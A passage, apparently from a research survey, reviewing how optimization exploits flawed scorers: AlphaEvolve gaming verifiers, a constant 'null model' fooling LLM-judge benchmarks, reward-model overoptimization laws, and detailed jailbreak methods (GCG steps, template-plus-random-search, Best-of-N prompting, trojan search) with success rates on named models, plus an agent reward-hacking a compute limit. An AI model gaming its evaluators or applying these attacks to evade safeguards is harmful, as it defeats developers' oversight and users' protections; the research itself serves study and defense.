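AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, applies the same approach to mathematics. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems, most of which involve finding an object that maximizes or minimizes some quantity. In its usual mode, AlphaEvolve evolves search programs. Each program gets a fixed amount of time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and is scored by the best object it finds. Both the evolution of programs and the search each program runs can exploit a mistake in the verifier, the program that checks the objects.

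The group saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was verifiers that replaced a condition on infinitely many points with a check on a finite number of them. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the verifier looks only at multiples of 0.1. The function

$$f(x) = \cos(20\pi x)$$

equals 1 at every point that the verifier checks and −1 halfway between them, so it passes. (This example is much cruder than a real one.) Another cause was the use of cheap, unreliable language models as part of the scoring. Terence Tao's blog post of November 2025 on the project adds degenerate solutions and scoring that was too forgiving of approximate ones, and calls AlphaEvolve "extremely good at locating 'exploits'".

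A stricter verifier can make the search harder. For a problem about cylinders that must all touch each other, the group could have counted the touching cylinders and rejected every illegal arrangement, but AlphaEvolve did better with a score based on the distances between the cylinders, because it could follow small improvements. Uesato's group had the same problem with the humanoid, where the result showed only whether it fell. A score that gives credit for near misses needs a separate, exact check at the end.

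Researchers using AlphaEvolve ran into similar problems. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) mentions apparently perfect scores that came from weak tests or a defect in the scoring. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with the system, lists "meaningless progress" among the difficulties, such as a program that exploits the evaluator by returning the wrong type of data.

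Despite the loopholes, AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Mathematics has an advantage here because its final product is usually an object that people can check without trusting the program that found it.

### A constant answer that beat real chatbots

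Many chatbot benchmarks use a language model as the judge. In AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, a version of GPT-4 compares a chatbot's answer to each of 805 instructions with a reference model's answer and picks the better one. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) attacked three such benchmarks by submitting a "null model", a program that ignores the instruction and always returns the same text.

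Texts that contained only self-praise won less than 1% of the comparisons. The researchers then hand-wrote a text that confused the judge about which part of its input to grade. Finally, they put a string of tokens in front of this text and improved the string by random search, using the judge's probability of preferring the null model as the score. They assumed the real test instructions were secret, so they ran the search on a few instructions from a public collection.

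| Submission | AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best verified chatbot | 57.5% | 82.6% | 8.96 |
| Handwritten constant text | 76.8% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| The same, with random search | 86.5% | 83.0% | 9.55 |

On AlpacaEval, the handwritten text accounted for most of the win rate, and random search added about ten points. On the other two benchmarks, the handwritten text alone would have scored below the best chatbot, and random search raised its score above the chatbot's. A string found by random search did not work on GPT-4 without the handwritten text.

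The results were very different with Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models as judges. The handwritten text won only 2.9% of comparisons with the smaller model as judge and 0.4% with the larger one. Random search raised these figures to 95.4% and 95.1%. Zheng's group suggests that the handwritten text has less effect on the Llama models because they are worse at following instructions. The search also ran for 8,192 steps, compared with 384 for GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, so the Llama and GPT-4 results aren't directly comparable. A longer search might have improved the GPT-4 results further.

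AlpacaEval corrects its win rate for length because judges tend to prefer long answers. The constant text was short, so the correction raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

Two simple defenses failed. One was to keep the judge's exact instructions secret and publish only reworded versions. Strings that the group had optimized on reworded versions still won 92.1% of comparisons under the official instructions, with the smaller Llama model as judge. The other was to filter out text to which a language model assigns low probability. With the threshold set to pass all of GPT-4's answers, the handwritten text passed too.

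Attackers who use a language model as a scorer have the same weakness, and one of the attacks by Nasr's group gamed its scorer.

### How far to optimize a reward model

Developers often train a language model to score well on a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The reward model's predictions are imperfect, so as the language model's scores rise, its answers may eventually get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when this happens.

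Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers for the smaller models' scores and measured how the gold model's score changed.

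They optimized with best-of-n, which uses the small reward model to select one of $n$ answers, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

To measure how much optimization had taken place, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which tells how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, the formula is easy to derive. Rank all possible answers by score and let $u$ be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, while the best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$. Therefore

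$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score followed one law for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The score starts at zero for the original model. The constant $a$ determines how fast it rises at first, and $b$ determines how strongly the reward model's flaws reduce it. For best-of-n, the score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$.

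If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ (round numbers chosen for illustration, not values that Gao's group measured), the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to a KL of 6.25 and an $n$ of about 1,400.

| $n$ | KL | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

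Ten samples give 72% of the greatest possible gain. After the peak, the reward declines slowly and would return to zero only at about 200 billion samples. Best-of-n is a fairly gentle way to optimize because KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is where $\log d = a/b - 1$. Gao's group fitted $a$ and $b$ separately for each method, so this peak can't be calculated from the earlier values, which would put it at a $d$ of about 55. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so KL is a poor way to compare them. When the group compared the methods by the small reward model's score, they looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

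Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They also found that larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so more optimization was safe.

Random errors alone can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Choosing the highest score then partly selects for lucky noise, and the expected true quality rises by only

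$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

for each point of score. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. That is disappointing, but more optimization still helps. For the true score to fall, the reward model's errors must get worse at the extremes. Gao's group gives the example of a model that has learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and goes on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

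The study is limited because its gold model is only a model of human preferences, so the experiment leaves out errors in people's own judgments. The paper also considered its language models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the laws might break down for models that could. This warning matters more now because the models of 2026 are far more capable.

### Later work on the laws

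Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on human comparisons, but they have the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the scaling law for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality.

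Gao's group had found no clean law for how the amount of comparison data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL that the optimizer may use, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}.$$

The $\log M$ appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and, in the group's model, give no information about any others. Even someone who knew which of those answers was best could gain only the gap between the best of $2M$ random draws and the average. For a bell curve, that gap grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$.

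They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score rose with $M$ about as the law predicts, although a plain $\log M$ fit nearly as well for the smallest reward models. The evidence is therefore stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

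For best-of-n, the theory suggests that the useful number of samples grows between the square root of $M$ and $M$. Beyond that, a developer needs more comparisons rather than more samples.

### Repairing the score

Most of the older cases were easy to fix once somebody looked at what the search had produced rather than at its score. But the next search may find another flaw. William Punch and some physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the search found a solution that violated a different law of physics, and the physicists gave up the collaboration.

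For a reward model, the equivalent repair is to collect new human comparisons of the answers that the optimized model now gives, retrain the reward model, and continue. Gao's group calculated what this would achieve if the constants stayed the same and each of $k$ rounds covered an equal part of the distance $d$. The final reward would be higher by

$$b\,d \log k.$$

The gain comes entirely from the $b$ term. Retraining would not recover what the optimizer loses to random noise, because that loss is part of $a$.

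Benchmark designers have started to plan for exploits. *CANN Bench* (2026), a kernel benchmark, gives credit for speed only if the evaluator can confirm that the output is correct and that the submitted kernel did the measured work. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares the score an agent can see with its performance on hidden tasks, so a gap between the two reveals an exploit even if nobody knows how it works.

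*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses reward hacking to improve benchmarks. One AI agent looks for ways to cheat a benchmark, another repairs the scoring, and the two alternate. This resembles the nine rounds of attack and defense that Tseng's group ran on a Go program, and it presumably has the same weakness, since the fixer can only repair exploits the hacker has found.

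Where a complete check exists, it avoids this problem. For one of AlphaEvolve's geometric constructions, a second AI system derived a proof that the construction works for a whole family of cases, and a third translated the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. Even with more search, a false construction could have passed that test only if Lean had a bug or the statement to prove contained a mistake.

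## Random search for suffixes that defeat refusal training

Zheng's group used random search to find a string of tokens that fools a judge. The same kind of search can find a suffix that gets a language model to answer a harmful request instead of refusing. It is harder to tell how much the search contributes here than in attacks on images, because many of these attacks also use a human-written prompt.

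### Text attacks that missed known solutions

Gradients are a poorer guide for text than for images because they describe the effect of tiny changes. PGD can make a pixel slightly brighter, but a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, with nothing halfway between two tokens, so swapping one is always a large change.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, asked whether the text attacks of the time were strong enough to test safety training. They used two gradient-based attacks, ARCA and GBDA, to add 30 tokens to a conversation and make the model produce a toxic phrase. ARCA, the stronger attack, succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 61% on a LLaMA model without safety training. On Vicuna, which had some safety training, it succeeded at most 8% of the time, either because the training had worked or because the attack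 was too weak to test it.

To find out which, the group built tests with known solutions:

1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia.
2. Put every possible short sequence of tokens in front of it, or a million random ones if there are too many, and record what GPT-2 writes next.
3. Pick an output that occurs for only about one sequence in a million, and make it the target.
4. Run the attack and see whether it finds any sequence that produces the target.

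| Method | Solved with the original number of tokens | Solved with ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

Brute force gets 100% by construction, because the group kept only cases that brute force had solved. It is also inefficient. At a success rate of one in a million per try, it needs about three million tries for a 95% chance of success. But the gradient-based attacks failed on most of these cases, even when they could use many more tokens. Their failure against Vicuna was therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

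Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept both images and text. Altering the image with projected gradient descent (PGD) produced harmful outputs every time, so safety training had not removed the models' ability to produce them. They conjectured that a better text attack would also succeed, and such an attack appeared the following month.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

That attack was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, ran with a suffix of 20 tokens. GCG adjusts the suffix until the model begins its reply by agreeing to the request, since a model that has started to agree will often continue. If $x$ is the whole prompt and $y$ is the agreeable opening, with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_H$, the loss is

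$$L(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every position in the suffix.
2. For each position, use the gradient to shortlist the 256 tokens that look most likely to lower the loss.
3. Draw 512 candidates at random. Each one replaces a single token of the current suffix with one from the shortlist for that position.
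4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its exact loss.
5. Continue from the candidate with the lowest loss.

The software represents each token as a long list of numbers, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Let $g_{i,v}$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the entry for token $v$ at position $i$. Replacing token $a$ with token $v$ then changes the loss by roughly

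$$g_{i,v} - g_{i,a}.$$

This estimate extrapolates linearly far beyond the range where a linear approximation is likely to be accurate, so GCG uses it only to shortlist candidates, then chooses among them by their exact loss.

GCG is thus already about half random search. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which gives 640,000 possible swaps for a 20-token suffix. The gradient narrows these to 5,120, and GCG tests at most 512 of them, chosen at random. The usual 500 steps take 256,000 queries. By the standard estimate, computing a gradient takes about as much computation as three ordinary runs of the model, so the 500 gradients add about 0.6% to the total. An evaluator can therefore turn GCG into a random search by sampling from all the possible swaps instead, with almost the same computation per step.

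Zou and colleagues tested GCG on 100 harmful requests, with a separate suffix for each.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 4% | 0% |
| PEZ | 11% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 95% | 45% |
| GCG | 99% | 56% |

The 99% success rate on Vicuna suggests that the earlier 8% in Carlini's study reflected a failure of the attack, although the two studies used different tasks. The two weakest methods here, GBDA and PEZ, rely most heavily on gradients. AutoPrompt is nearly the same as GCG, except that it fixes one position in advance at each step and tests replacements only there. GCG spreads its random draws over all positions, which raised the success rate on Llama-2 by 11 percentage points. When the goal was to make Llama-2 write an exact harmful string, the same change raised the rate from 3% to 57%.

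### A handwritten template, random search and reuse

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion searched for suffixes without using gradients. All three had worked on Square Attack, and they applied much the same search loop to text. They put the harmful request into a handwritten template, added a suffix and changed a few of its tokens at random in each iteration. They kept a change if it raised the probability that the reply would begin with a chosen word, such as "Sure". The search ran for up to 10,000 iterations, stopping early if the attack succeeded.

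Each iteration tests one candidate, so a full run takes about 4% as many queries as GCG usually does, although the researchers sometimes restarted the search. They also started searches for hard requests from suffixes that had already worked on easier ones.

On Llama-2-Chat-7B, the template alone never succeeded. Random search raised the success rate to 50%, and reusing a suffix found by an earlier search raised it to 100%, with GPT-4 judging the replies. Every success on this model therefore depended on random search. But the search always started from the template, so these figures don't show how well random search would work without a template.

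Reuse also saves a lot of time. On Llama-3-8B, 4,000 iterations took 20.9 minutes on one A100 GPU, but with reuse most requests needed fewer than 200 iterations, and fewer than 10% needed 4,000. These counts exclude finding the first suffix. Excluding it is reasonable for an attacker with many requests, who has to find it only once, but makes comparisons with attacks that start afresh on every request less fair.

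The probability of the first word is only a rough proxy for the attack's success. Zou and colleagues had decided against targeting just the first word, because a suffix can get the model to say "Sure" by changing the subject. A template that specifies how the reply should continue can presumably help prevent this. Even so, in a later test of the same attack, Google's Gemma-7B soon began its replies with the chosen word but often refused immediately afterward.

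### R2D2 and the limits of training against GCG

R2D2, the adversarially trained model from the opening section, tests whether a developer can train this weakness away. *HarmBench* (2024), a comparison of 18 attacks on 33 language models, introduced it. The developers started from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, and kept a pool of 180 harmful requests with suffixes. In each of 500 rounds, they improved eight of the suffixes with five steps of GCG and then trained the model on them with the loss

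$$-\log\left(1 - p(\text{agreement} \mid x)\right) - \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x),$$

plus a term for ordinary conversation. The first part makes the agreeable opening less likely, and the second makes a fixed refusal more likely. Every 50 rounds they reset a fifth of the pool so that the suffixes would stay varied. A single full GCG attack took about 20 minutes, so running one from scratch for every training example would have been far too slow. The whole training used 20,000 steps of GCG, as many as 40 full attacks.

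R2D2 resisted GCG well, with the attack succeeding 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% on Llama-2-7B. The usual template from *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* did little better on R2D2, succeeding 8% of the time by itself and 12% with random search and reused suffixes. A handwritten prompt that used in-context learning, with examples placed before the request, succeeded 90% of the time without any search.

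R2D2 failed because its training had covered one kind of prompt, a request followed by an optimized suffix, and its refusals didn't carry over to a prompt built differently. If masked gradients had been the main problem, random search should have done much better than 12%. The developers could have added random suffix search to their tests and still concluded that the model was robust.

*HarmBench* had already reported that R2D2 improved robustness to every attack tested, but less against attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which another language model rewrites the request. The paper suggested training against several different kinds of attack.

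### Hunting for trojans

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion also used random search to win a contest at a 2024 machine-learning security conference. According to *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024), the organizers had trained five copies of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests except when a secret string, or trojan, followed the request. Contestants had to find, for each model, a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. A reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

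| Entry | Method | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers' own trojans | Known in advance | −37.7 |
| First place | Random search on a shortened list of tokens, or guided by gradients | −33.4 |
| Second place | Shortened list, then a ranking of combinations | −29.7 |
| Third place | Genetic algorithm that includes GCG | −20.4 |
| No trojan | None | 12.0 |

The winners' basic method was the same loop, replacing one random token at a time. This was very inefficient with the full vocabulary, which allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ strings of five tokens, so they narrowed the candidates by comparing the five models. Each model represents a token as a vector of numbers, which training adjusts. All five models had started from the same base, so the vectors for the tokens in one model's trojan should have moved unusually far from the vectors for the same tokens in the other models. This left between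 33 and 62 candidate tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Even 62 tokens allow only about 900 million strings of five, few enough for a step-by-step search.

On two models, the winners could also use a gradient to pick 1,024 promising tokens. One string they found this way made the answers more harmful than the organizers' trojan did, though the two shared no tokens.

The contest is therefore only modest evidence that crude search works, because the winning search depended on information about where to look. Most people who want to check a model for trojans won't have four sister models to compare it with. The third-place team used evolutionary search, but its largest improvements came from the GCG steps.

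### What the gradient adds at equal cost

Several studies allow a more direct comparison. *PAL* (2024) describes an improved version of GCG and a variant that draws candidates at random instead of from the gradient's shortlist. It also describes an attack that needs only query access to the target and takes its gradients from a different model, along with a random version of that attack. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) gives GCG and a random local search 250,000 evaluations each. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) compares five attacks on ten models and counts the computation each one uses. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 attacks with the same limit on computation.

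The table gives success rates, except in the last row, which gives the average loss (lower is better).

| Comparison | Handwritten template | With gradients | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PAL*, full access, Llama-2-7B | None | 94% | 78% |
| *PAL*, queries only, Llama-2-7B | None | 48% | 26% |
| Nurlanov and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | None | 45% | 42% |
| Boreiko and colleagues, ten models | Random search only | 28% | 89% |
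| *Claudini*, five models | None | 4.43 | 12.33 |

The top row comes closest to isolating the gradient. Over 1,000 steps, removing it lowered the success rate by 16 points, and the paper concludes that gradients are "only moderately useful" for attacks like GCG. The random version seems to have used a different loss as well, so the gradient's own share of the 16 points is uncertain. The original GCG stayed at 56%, below the improved attack without gradients. Much of the difference came from a missing space: Llama-2 is much more likely to begin its replies with a space, and the original target left it out. Adding the space alone raised GCG from 56% to 76%, a larger change than removing the gradient made.

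Gradients helped more when queries were scarce. With 25,000 queries per request and gradients from Vicuna, the attack succeeded nearly twice as often as its random version. But each success cost an estimated \$1.54 with gradients and \$0.60 without, because running the second model is expensive. The random version may look better than it is by this measure, since it probably succeeded on the easier requests.

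Nurlanov and colleagues found almost no difference between random search and GCG, and the margins of error (four and five points) overlap. Their full method, RAILS, reached 80%, but most of the improvement came after the search. RAILS saves the suffixes it has tried and selects 100 of them, half for their low loss and half from different stages of the search. It then tries these on the model and uses a classifier to find which ones draw harmful answers. GCG submitted only one suffix per request but could presumably use the same selection, so the 80% shouldn't count as evidence that random search works better than gradients.

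### A template on one side only

In the study by Boreiko and colleagues, random search was the best attack in both success rate and computational efficiency. But it kept its handwritten template and GCG had none, so the very large gap between these two complete attacks is weak evidence about the value of the gradient. The attacks also had their own stopping rules, so they didn't all use the same amount of computation.

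The study's main purpose was to test a filter that blocks unnatural text. The group counted how often each token follows another in a collection of a trillion tokens, which gives a probability $P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})$ for each pair. For eight tokens in a row, the filter computes the perplexity

$$\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7},$$

which is high when the pairs are rare. It blocks a prompt if any such stretch goes above about 38,000, a limit that lets through 99.9% of normal text.

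The filter stopped nearly all of the suffixes that GCG and random search had found without it. The group then adapted both attacks to make only changes that would pass the filter. Random search recovered to 82% success, compared with 89% without the filter, and GCG to 24%, compared with 28%. At a stricter setting that blocked about 5% of normal text, random search struggled to exceed 25% on Llama-2-7B, but few services would accept that many false alarms.

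### Forcing ten random tokens

*Claudini* removes templates and other jailbreaking tricks from every attack. The task is to find a 15-token suffix that makes the model write ten randomly chosen tokens. An attack can't succeed by finding a way around refusals, so the test measures only how well the attack optimizes the suffix.

Random search did badly, with an average loss nearly three times GCG's. Even the best gradient-free method in the comparison only got its loss down to 10.51. RAILS, which had roughly tied with GCG in its basic form on Llama-2, had a loss of 13.01. According to the paper, a poor rank on this task doesn't mean an attack is weak at jailbreaking.

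The most likely explanation is that jailbreaking is an easier search problem than forcing a model to output a random sequence of ten tokens. Many suffixes can make a model comply, and its response doesn't have to match the target wording. In one *PAL* test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, only six of 37 successful jailbreaks repeated the target sentence. The model must reproduce a random sequence exactly, so useful changes to the suffix are much rarer, and a method that can predict which changes will help has a bigger advantage.

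### Newer models

Llama-2 and Vicuna date from 2023, so most of the results above are weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026. Results for the slightly newer models in the study by Boreiko and colleagues show how much conclusions about progress can depend on the choice of attack. These are success rates without the filter.

| Model | GCG | Template and random search |
|---|---|---|
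| Llama-2-7B | 36% | 82% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 97% |

A developer who used only GCG would conclude that the newer models were much more robust, but the other attack suggests that they were less so. The group suspects that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 to resist gibberish, because the suffixes that worked on it looked more like natural text. If so, this is a milder version of what happened with R2D2.

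Gradient attacks have also defeated newer defenses. In *Claudini*, AI agents repeatedly modified existing attack programs and tested the results. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that checks messages for harmful content. The best existing attack got 48% of 40 harmful requests past it, and the best agent-designed attack got 80% past. The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection. The success rate against it rose from 82% to 100%, though the injected task was only to print one fixed word.

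The agents mostly combined and tuned known methods, and their few new ideas were mainly ways to escape dead ends. One attack changed some tokens at random when progress stalled. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (*Breadth Beats Depth*, 2026) likewise improved several GCG-type attacks by running many short searches and continuing only the promising ones. Random exploration is therefore useful in gradient attacks, even where it does badly alone.

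One agent also began to cheat after about 95 versions, by trying many random seeds and starting each run from the best suffix of the previous one. *Claudini* counts this as reward hacking because it avoids the limit on computation, and the cheats did not help on new requests. Reusing suffixes in much the same way helped random search on Llama-2. It is a sensible tactic for an attacker, but a comparison at equal computation has to include the earlier runs.

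Developers of leading commercial models don't release the weights, so an attacker often has to prepare suffixes on open models and hope they transfer. Random search can optimize one suffix against several models that tokenize text differently, which is difficult with gradients. Nurlanov and colleagues reached a 51% success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro this way, compared with 12.5% for transferred GCG suffixes. On GPT-4 Turbo the difference was smaller, 22% compared with 19.5%.

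Running random search directly on a commercial model requires token probabilities, which some developers don't provide. Anthropic's Claude models did not expose them in 2024, so *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* instead either transferred an attack or used a feature that let the researchers write the beginning of Claude's reply. Between them, these methods reached 100% success on every Claude model tested.

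## Best-of-N jailbreaking by repeated random variation

An attacker who can't see token probabilities can still use blind sampling, sending random variations of a request until the model answers one. Hughes, Price and colleagues tried this on eight language models in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). With up to 10,000 tries per request, it worked for about half or more of the requests on every model.

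### Blind sampling against commercial models

For each harmful request, the attack works like this:

1. Make random changes to the way the request is written, leaving it readable and its meaning the same.
2. Send the result to the model.
3. Have another model, GPT-4o, judge whether the reply is harmful.
4. Stop if it is. Otherwise return to step 1 with the original request, until the tries run out.

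Hughes's group used 159 requests from *HarmBench*. When they sent each request once, unaltered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one (0.6%). With random variation, the attack succeeded on 41% of the requests within 100 tries and on 78% within 10,000. The rates at 10,000 tries were 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro with Google's optional safety filter turned off. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on half of the requests within 100 tries, at a cost of about \$9.

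The attack also succeeded on 52% of the requests against Circuit Breakers, a defense that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. It succeeded on 94% against an ordinary Llama model of the same size, so the defense helped, but far less than it would appear to in a test with one try per request.

Similar random changes to images and to recordings of spoken requests worked too. With up to 7,200 tries, success rates ranged from 25% to 88% for images and from 59% to 87% for audio. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Hughes and colleagues added that the attack works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem before they answer.

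With this many tries, even a very accurate judge can produce misleading results, as a flawed reward model does under best-of-N. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, an attack with 10,000 tries has a 63% chance of at least one false success on a model that never gives a harmful answer.

The researchers therefore read every flagged reply themselves. They counted a reply as harmful if it contained any information relevant to the request, even if incomplete. If they rejected a reply, they counted the request as a failure, although the attack had already stopped and might have succeeded with more tries. As a result, the reported rates may be slightly too low for some models.

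### What the random changes add

A language model picks each token partly at random, so repeating the same request can also produce a different reply. To measure how much the changes in wording mattered, Hughes's group sent each plain request 500 times and compared the results with those from 500 random variants. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the variants succeeded on 24% of the requests, about 3.5 times as many as plain repetition. On GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they succeeded on more than half, which was 3.5 times as many as plain repetition for one model and 22 times as many for the other.

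The group also lowered the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same reply to the same prompt every time, and repeating the plain request achieved little. Randomly varying the prompt still worked, although the success rate on text was between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 percentage points (Gemini 1.5 Pro) lower than at the normal temperature.

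But a prompt that has worked once usually fails when it is sent again. When the researchers sent successful prompts another 100 times each, the prompts worked about 20% of the time overall, and about 30% of the time for text.

Those figures are low, but they don't mean that the wording was irrelevant. Let $q$ be the chance that a particular variant succeeds. The attack is more likely to stop at a variant with a high $q$, so the expected repeat rate for one request is

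$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2]}{\mathbb{E}[q]}.$$

If every variant had a 1% chance, a successful prompt would work again 1% of the time. If one variant in 50 had a 50% chance and the rest had none, the average chance would still be 1%, but a successful prompt would work again half the time. The measured 30% therefore suggests that some variants are much better than others. (Easy requests, on which many variants work, also raise the average.)

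Nobody has found a simple rule for what makes a variant work. Hughes and colleagues found no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the subject of the request, and the models could not tell successful prompts from unsuccessful ones. The difficulty of a request was more predictable, since requests that took many tries on one model usually took many on the others.

The attack becomes much more efficient when it starts from a better prompt. The group began each prompt with a long series of invented conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this addition alone succeeded on only 6.3% of the requests, but combining it with random variation reduced the number of tries needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274. Random search similarly worked well with a handwritten template on Llama-2.

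### The reported power law

Hughes's group found that success rates on most models followed the formula

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = a N^{-b},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate after $N$ tries per request, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. When the success rate is high, $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$ is close to $1 - \mathrm{ASR}$, the share of requests that the attack has not yet broken. The law then means that every tenfold increase in tries divides this share by the same number, $10^b$.

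The two success rates against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 tries and 78% at 10,000, give a $b$ of about 0.28. If the law continued to hold, the attack would need about 220,000 tries per request to reach 90% and about 3 million to reach 95%.

A law like this lets a developer estimate the risk from a large attack by running a smaller one. The researchers fitted the law to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The predictions were too low for the most vulnerable models.

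The power law is surprising at first because, for a single request with a fixed chance $p$ of success per try, the failure rate $(1-p)^N$ falls exponentially, eventually much faster than any power of $N$. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data from Hughes's group and found that the failure rate on each request does fall exponentially. The power law appears only in the average, because $p$ varies between requests and is extremely small for a few of them.

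An example shows how much this matters. Suppose first that every request has $p = 1\%$. Then suppose that $p$ varies but still averages 1%, following a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for unknown probabilities. With the parameters 1 and 99, the average chance that all $N$ tries fail is easy to calculate:

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N \cdot 99(1-p)^{98} \, dp = \frac{99}{99+N}.$$

The last row of the table has the same average again but more variation, with more of the requests close to $p = 0$.

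| How $p$ varies | 1 try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Beta(0.3, 29.7) | 1% | 36% | 66% | 83% |

The success rates are the same after one try but very different after 1,000. By then, the attack has succeeded on nearly every request with a $p$ of 1%, and most of the remaining requests have a $p$ well below 0.1%. Further progress depends on how many of these low-$p$ requests there are.

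More generally, suppose that near zero, the density of requests with success probability $p$ is $C p^{b-1}$. For small $p$, $(1-p)^N$ is close to $e^{-Np}$, so the share of unbroken requests after many tries is about

$$\int_0^\infty C p^{b-1} e^{-Np} \, dp = C \, \Gamma(b) \, N^{-b},$$

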